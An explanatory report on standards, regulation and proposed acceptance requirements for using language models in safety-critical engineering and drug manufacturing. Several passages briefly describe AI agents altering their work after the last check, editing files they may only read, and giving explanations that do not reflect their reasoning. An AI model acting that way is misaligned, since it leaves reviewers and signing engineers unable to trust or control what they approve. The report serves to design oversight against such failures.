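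Server software can now make a language model's output repeatable, though the model runs more slowly. The larger problem is that a model's success on one request is much weaker evidence about a reworded request than a compiler's success on one loop is about the next, because a compiler translates every loop by the same written rules.

The firm also has to state what the tool is for. Engineers can test a tool that "translates this set of diagrams into C code", but not one that "writes correct braking code from any description", because nobody can list all the descriptions. Narrowing the job makes testing easier, as when Upadhyay and Reinhart had a model fill in a form and used fixed templates for the equations.

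Finally, users of a qualified tool need to know how it fails. If a compiler mistranslates an unusual kind of statement, its maker can publish the fault and programmers can avoid that statement until the maker fixes it. Researchers have found patterns in language models' errors, such as trouble with the shape functions of one plate element, but they have no complete list. Further training that removes one error can also introduce others.

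Siddique adds that tool qualification under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 covers whether a tool's output is correct, but not how that output changes what engineers think about. Siddique would therefore qualify the whole workflow rather than the tool.

In aviation, EASA describes its guidance as one acceptable way to comply. A manufacturer may propose another, but it would have to show that the alternative gives an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval.

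### The draft standard for AI and functional safety

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are writing a specification that would address AI tools directly. ISO/IEC TS 22440 has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project listing for Part 1, it covers three situations:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that triggers a brake
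- conventional safety equipment that protects people from a machine controlled by AI
- AI that helps to design, develop or verify a safety function

The model that writes braking code is in the third group. Siddique reports that Annex C of Part 1 covers the qualification of AI tools, but criticises the annex for not addressing how AI output affects the engineers who read it.

TS 22440 should be treated as a draft. DIN lists Part 1 as a project, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. The published document on the subject is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes risks and available methods for the same three situations. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a firm could be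 certified against.

### Judging a result by what it will be used for

In a second tradition, engineers who use simulations judge whether a computer model of something physical, such as a pressure vessel, is good enough for a particular decision. NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers assessed a foam strike on the wing with a program calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. The program may have been adequate for small debris, but nobody had shown that it was adequate for a piece this large. Under the NASA standard, engineers rate a simulation on several factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and how much the results change when the inputs do, and report those ratings to whoever makes the decision.

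ASME V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies the same idea to medical devices. An engineer first states the question, then defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering it. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on what happens if the decision is wrong. Higher-risk uses require stronger evidence supporting the model.

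What an engineer needs depends on the context of use. For example, suppose a language model has written a program that calculates the stresses in the pressure vessel.

| Context of use | Influence of the program | Harm if the decision is wrong | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of five shapes to prototype | Medium | A wasted prototype | One hand calculation |
| Setting the wall thickness, with a separate calculation and a pressure test to follow | Medium | A burst vessel, if both later checks miss the error | Known solutions and mesh refinement |
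| Replacing the pressure test | High | A burst vessel | All of the above, plus measurements from similar vessels at similar pressures |

The program is identical in all three rows. Assessing the program suits language models better than tool qualification does, because the engineer can ignore how the model wrote it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applied similar reasoning to part of an aircraft wing. AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape, which passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, and conventional software calculated the stresses. The stresses were within their limits, but as the mesh became finer, the results didn't settle enough to meet a condition set in advance. Tan therefore referred the stress criteria to an engineer's judgement instead of counting them as passed.

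The approach has less to offer for hazard studies, which have no measured result to compare with.

### The FDA's framework for AI in drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has extended this second tradition to AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft and wouldn't be legally binding even when final. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it cites ASME V&V 40 as an influence. A company would follow seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

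The FDA's draft guidance would apply if a company used a language model to pick out possible side effects from doctors' reports. It wouldn't apply to drug discovery, or to office work such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided that the work has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A model that copies a figure wrongly into a submission can affect what the FDA believes about a drug, so a company can rely on the exemption for office work only if it checks the submission well enough to catch such errors.

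The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that the principles include managing risk throughout a product's life and following current AI standards.

### A proposed European ban in medicine manufacturing

European regulators are stricter about AI in the manufacture of medicines. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), sets conditions for AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs, so generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Firms may use them in non-critical work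 if qualified people are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

The reason given is weaker than it looks, since a firm can run some language models so that identical inputs do give identical outputs. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, offers better reasons. Four of the draft's own controls are hard to apply to a language model:

- Firms must show that the test data played no part in training, but they can't inspect what a commercial model learned from.
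- They must record which features of the input led to a decision, but a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached the answer.
- They should have the model mark doubtful cases as undecided, but a model can be confidently wrong.
- They must control changes to the model, but the provider may make changes they can't see.

Some of these obstacles are smaller than Drapeau suggests. The draft allows firms to collect test data after training has finished, so a manufacturer could test a model on incidents recorded after its release. A downloaded model can't change without the firm's knowledge. A model's stated confidence is imperfect but carries some information. The problem of explanations looks the hardest to overcome.

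Any AI model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes.

The draft also says that if a firm tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, the firm should monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual job, and keep records. For critical work, this may mean checking every output.

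Even when people review every output, they can miss errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of production incidents. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A later review of several months' ratings found that one packaging site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and when it didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated incidents as medium or low, including some that should have been high. Reviewers could not easily have seen this by looking at one incident at a time.

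The final text may not include the ban. Regulators received about 1,300 comments in 2025. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, indicates support for allowing generative AI. EMA asked experts how well guardrails can prevent or contain invented data, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight to be enough. EMA planned to finish the text by the end of 2026, but Pharmaceutical Online reported on 4 November that the text was still a consultation draft.

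### An American firm that relied on an AI agent

The FDA has acted under its existing rules. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the company had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control. According to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, the company also told inspectors that it hadn't known about a legal requirement because the requirement never appeared in its AI agent's output.

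Catching that omission required someone who knew the law independently, because proofreading the agent's documents wouldn't have revealed it. Besides the company's use of AI, the letter cited insanitary conditions and inadequate testing for microbes. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company has since stopped making drugs.

### Aviation and nuclear regulators

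Aviation's new rules mainly cover AI on board the aircraft. Tan describes ED-324 (also called ARP6983) as a joint European and American standard for developing machine-learning components. It was still a draft in October 2026. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 would add guidance on trustworthy AI. Neither is meant primarily for engineers who use a language model to write ordinary flight software, so DO-178C and DO-330 remain the main references for that work.

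In September 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out non-binding principles, under which the care needed depends on the consequences of a failure and how autonomously the AI operates.

Older rules are more specific. US law requires someone other than the designer to verify a nuclear plant's safety-related designs. If an engineer uses a language model to calculate the stress in a coolant pipe, a second person must still verify the design, and the engineer who wrote the prompt would probably not be independent enough to do so.

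### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

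Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

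Much of the work discussed here probably falls outside these duties because the Act classifies an AI system by its intended purpose. AI that controls a pressure vessel's safety valve could count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that helped an engineer choose the wall thickness probably wouldn't, although either could cause the vessel to burst. The Act sets no minimum for the share of errors a human overseer must catch.

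### The engineer who signs

In the US and Canada, the law reserves certain engineering work for licensed engineers, who sign and seal their designs. The signature means the engineer had "responsible charge", or real control over the work and its technical decisions. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign plans in fields where they lack competence or plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

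The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board applied the requirement of responsible charge to AI in a 2024 opinion, Case 24-02, about a fictional engineer who used AI to draft a report and design drawings. The board did not object to the use of AI in itself, but it found that the engineer's brief, high-level review of the drawings was not enough for responsible charge. The drawings contained errors, including missing safety features. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise says that AI can't be held accountable or replace an engineer's professional judgement.

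These bodies treat a language model rather like a junior colleague whose work a senior engineer signs. However, a senior engineer can ask a junior why they chose a formula, whereas a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The senior engineer also learns over the years which mistakes a junior tends to make, but an update can change the mistakes a model tends to make. A model can also produce 200 rows of a hazard study in 20 minutes, far faster than one person could.

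Tan similarly argues that a person's recorded acceptance gives a result authority but doesn't make it correct. The signature determines who is responsible if a design fails. An engineer who signs those 200 rows after an hour's reading is fully responsible for them, including any hazard they omit.

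## What an acceptance standard for model-generated work would need

An engineer who signs a model's work needs to know how much evidence is enough to accept it. Existing rules mostly require a firm to qualify the tool or check all of its output, and language models are hard to qualify. Researchers and the US standards agency NIST have proposed other approaches. None is a complete acceptance standard, but together they cover much of what such a standard would need.

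### A written case for relying on the model

Pan and colleagues adapt methods that reliability engineers use for machines. Before giving an AI system more autonomy, a firm would write a "reliability case" under seven headings. The table gives an example entry under each heading for an imaginary agent that analyses steel brackets.

| Heading | Entry for the bracket agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Calculate the peak stress in a bracket from its drawing |
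| Operating limits | Steel brackets under steady loads |
| Definition of failure | A stress more than 5% too low, or a change to a file the agent may only read |
| Measures | Share of brackets correct in every run |
| Test data | Past brackets with trusted results |
| Monitoring | Errors found each month, and analyses completed |
| Limits and renewal | Not for repeated loads; retest after any change |

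Engineers would also use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a system could fail and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Pan and colleagues apply it at four levels. The bracket agent might calculate a stress wrongly, skip its mesh check, edit a drawing without permission, or send another agent a summary that leaves out a load. Tests should deliberately include reworded requests and broken tools, because random testing may rarely produce the conditions that matter most.

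Once the system is in use, staff report each failure, find its cause, correct it and check whether the failure rate falls. They can calculate that rate only if they also count how often the system is used. Pan and colleagues show why with companies' reports of disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
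|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, while Pony AI had the fewest disengagements but a rate 2.7 times Waymo's. Even these rates exclude any dangerous moment in which the car stayed in autonomous mode.

Comparable field records for AI agents don't exist yet, so nobody has measured how much such a programme improves reliability in use. Pan and colleagues would limit early use to tasks where a person confirms the output, such as finding records of similar failures.

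### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique argues that firms should qualify the whole workflow, including the order in which people and the model do their work. An assessor who sees only a finished hazard table may not be able to tell whether engineers thought through the hazards independently or only edited a model's draft. Siddique would have assessors ask which arrangement of people and AI produced each part of the analysis, whether the model is good enough for that arrangement, and where each safety claim came from.

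A firm that keeps records can already say who did what, and in what order. The firm will find it harder to judge whether the model is good enough, because Siddique's threshold is based on illustrative values.

The most practical part of the proposal is to choose an arrangement for each activity rather than for the whole project. For a bracket, an engineer might list the loads before seeing the model's work, since a missing load is hard to notice. The model could then write the solver's input, which a separate calculation can check.

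The workflow also has to leave enough time for review. Siddique treats cutting a safety analysis from 40 hours to 24 as a decision that affects safety as well as the schedule. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs can't exceed the reviewers' available hours. Naito cites research showing that after promotions reduced patent examiners' hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. Unlike a patent office, which can't control how many applications arrive, an engineering firm can have its model produce less.

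### Minimum scores

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial environment to real work. They don't propose a figure, and they warn against treating a good score as sufficient.

A standard that set a minimum only for consistency would accept the imaginary Tool A, which always gave the same wrong stress. A minimum for the share of tasks that a tool gets right in every run would exclude it. Consistency also isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of brainstorming, and a team that asks a model for ten lists of hazards similarly wants the lists to differ. Minimum scores therefore suit calculations better than searches for hazards.

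### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) presents draft voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every purpose. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, points out that the framework has no standard list of tests for every system to pass. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment on 24 November.

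Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the group that measured agent reliability, objects that the January draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages. NIST's approach is reasonable for estimating an average score, since new tasks usually add more information than repeats. But an engineer who needs to know whether an agent will get the same bracket right again has to run the agent on that task more than once.

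*Best Practice* (2026) builds on the January draft and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes the US, the UK and the EU. It tells evaluators to test a model under realistic conditions of use, compare automatic marking with human judgement on a sample, and record each change to a test and its effect. It doesn't cover agents in depth, or tests that need a specialist to judge professional work, so most safety-critical engineering is outside its scope.

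All this guidance helps a firm design a test. The firm still has to decide what result is good enough.

### Eight requirements

These proposals, together with the evidence on shared errors and weak review, suggest eight requirements. No standards body has adopted this list.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated task limits | Someone uses the model on work that nobody tested | A written list of permitted inputs, and a check that rejects the rest |
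| Errors graded by severity | A good average hides a few dangerous errors | Separate test results for each grade |
| Repeated runs on representative tasks | The firm accepts a tool after one lucky run | The share of the firm's own past tasks that the tool gets right in every run |
| A check with independent assumptions | The check repeats the model's mistake | A calculation or test that starts from the drawing, not the model's input file |
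| Reviewers tested with seeded errors | People approve work without really checking it | The share of planted errors found, including deleted items |
| A record of the exact version checked | Someone approves one version and uses another | A stored copy of the result, with the model, prompt, tools and input files behind it |
| Retesting after a change | Old evidence covers a new system | Test results for the current configuration |
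| Incident reports with total uses | Nobody can tell a rare error from a common one | Errors and completed uses, counted for each type of task |

The version record matters because an agent can alter its work after the last check, as happened with 6% of the wrong programs in the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents. Even a one-character edit almost certainly changes the hash, so an engineer can confirm that the approved report is the one in use by comparing hashes.

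Pan and colleagues propose documenting every change. How much a firm retests depends on what changed. A new version of the solver might require only the numerical tests, while a new model affects everything from reading the drawing onwards. Rabanser and colleagues also propose repeating tests at regular intervals, because databases and file formats change even when the agent doesn't.

Incident reports should include errors that reviewers caught, since these are far more common than accidents and show which mistakes the model makes. A month without reports may mean only that nobody looked, so it is best to read the reports alongside data on how well the reviewers catch planted errors.

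### One bracket at three levels of consequence

The following case is an illustration, not an existing rule, and its figures are invented. An agent analyses a steel bracket with an arm 150 mm long, 40 mm wide and 15 mm deep. One end is bolted to a wall and the other carries 2,000 N. The peak stress is 6*PL* / (*bd*²), where *P* is the load and *L*, *b* and *d* are the length, width and depth. The agent correctly reports the result as 200 MPa. The steel bends permanently at 350 MPa.

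On a test rig, the bracket holds a steady weight behind a guard, and if it failed, the engineers would lose a week's work. Before using it, they load it to 3,000 N, which is 1.5 times the working load. If it springs back undamaged, it can carry the working load with a margin of at least 1.5, so the engineers hardly depend on the agent's analysis.

In a passenger vehicle, the same bracket supports a seat, and the load alternates as the car moves. If the steel can withstand only 160 MPa when the stress reverses millions of times, the bracket will eventually crack, even though 200 MPa is the right answer for a single load and the bracket would pass the rig's load test. The mistake was to use an agent tested only on steady loads, and the stated task limits should have prevented that use.

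The number of copies of a design matters too. If the carmaker builds 200,000 vehicles, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a wrong analysis is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 200,000 have the same fault. A fatigue test, which loads a few prototypes repeatedly until they crack or outlast the vehicle's expected life, could reveal such a fault before production.

On an aircraft, the bracket holds the motor that moves a control surface, and its failure could cause a crash. Suppose the engineers want fewer than 1 in 10,000 analyses to contain a dangerous error. To show that the agent alone meets this target, by the 3/*n* rule, they would need it to analyze about 30,000 different brackets without making such an error, and few firms have that many on file. They therefore have to get most of their assurance from other analyses and tests.

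| Requirement | Test rig | Passenger vehicle | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: brackets with a stress dangerously too low | At most one in the test | None | None |
| Repeated runs | 30 past brackets, three runs each | 300 past brackets, three runs each | As for the vehicle, but a pass replaces no other check |
| Independent check | Load test | Hand calculation for every load, and fatigue tests | Full analysis by an engineer who hasn't seen the agent's, then strength and fatigue tests |
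| Seeded errors found by the reviewer | Not required, because of the load test | 40 of 50 | 90 of 100, including missing loads |

If the agent made no dangerous errors on 300 brackets, the carmaker could be 95% confident that it makes one on fewer than 1% of similar brackets. If it made one on 30 brackets, the rig's engineers could rule out only error rates above about 16%. That is tolerable because the load test follows. A reviewer who finds 40 of 50 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 67% and 89%. For one who finds 90 of 100, the range is 83% to 94%.

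The other four requirements are the same at every level, whether the bracket is for a rig or an aircraft. The firm writes down the task limits, records the version, retests after a change and counts uses. Without these, nobody can tell what the rest of the evidence applies to. They also take little effort, although retesting takes longer where the tests are larger. Before anyone uses the agent for a vehicle, the counted rig analyses could also show how often it misreads a drawing.

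### Objections and replies

The checks may take more time than the model saves. Suppose the agent saves three hours per bracket after all checks on that bracket. If the carmaker has trusted results on file and needs ten minutes to prepare each one, 300 test cases take 50 hours, and the agent saves that much time after 17 brackets. If an engineer has to work out each reference answer in four hours, the cases take 1,200 hours, and the agent has to analyse 400 brackets to save that much time. A firm that designs 40 brackets a year should then probably do the work without the agent. Siddique mentions vendors and consultants who promise to cut certification effort by 60–80%. If drafting is a quarter of certification effort, automating all the drafting can save at most 25%.

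Much of the list should apply to human work too, since a load test or a planted error works the same way whoever did the analysis. Firms rarely measure how often their engineers are wrong, so it can seem unfair to demand this of a model. Retesting after updates is more specific to models, because a provider can replace a model overnight and any new fault may then affect every firm that uses it.

Some would still accept light checking if the model makes fewer errors than people do. Naito replies that the total number of serious failures is what matters. If a model halves the error rate but a firm produces three times as many analyses, the number of errors rises by half. That reply is incomplete because the extra analyses could prevent accidents even as total errors rise, if some of them cover parts that engineers would otherwise have sized by guesswork.

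A provider may replace a model before a firm has finished testing it, but the firm can reuse its test cases on the replacement. If a program can mark the answers, an agent could probably repeat 900 runs overnight.

The objection is stronger for evidence from actual use. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish that from no change, even with two years of data. Many models won't stay in service that long. Reviewers may also need new tests, since a better model's remaining errors may be harder to find.

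**Gaming.** People tend to work towards whatever score decides acceptance. Marks reports that NIST's August draft warns of this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Engineers can do this without meaning to. If they adjust the prompt until the agent passes all 300 test brackets, the 1% limit no longer holds, because they chose the prompt to suit those brackets. They need to test the agent on a set they didn't use for the adjustments, and on another new set if it fails and they adjust the prompt again. Comparing test scores with the errors found in real work would show whether the scores still predict those errors.

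If approval takes months, an engineer with a deadline may use a chatbot without disclosing it. How often this happens in engineering is unclear, but a standard that sets the same requirements for a test rig as for an aircraft would make it more tempting. Light requirements for low-consequence work should help, as would letting staff report errors without blame. The Princeton researchers credit anonymous reporting with large safety gains in aviation. Firms can also apply the strictest checks to the result instead of the tool, since a fatigue test will crack a weak bracket even if nobody disclosed that a model analysed it.
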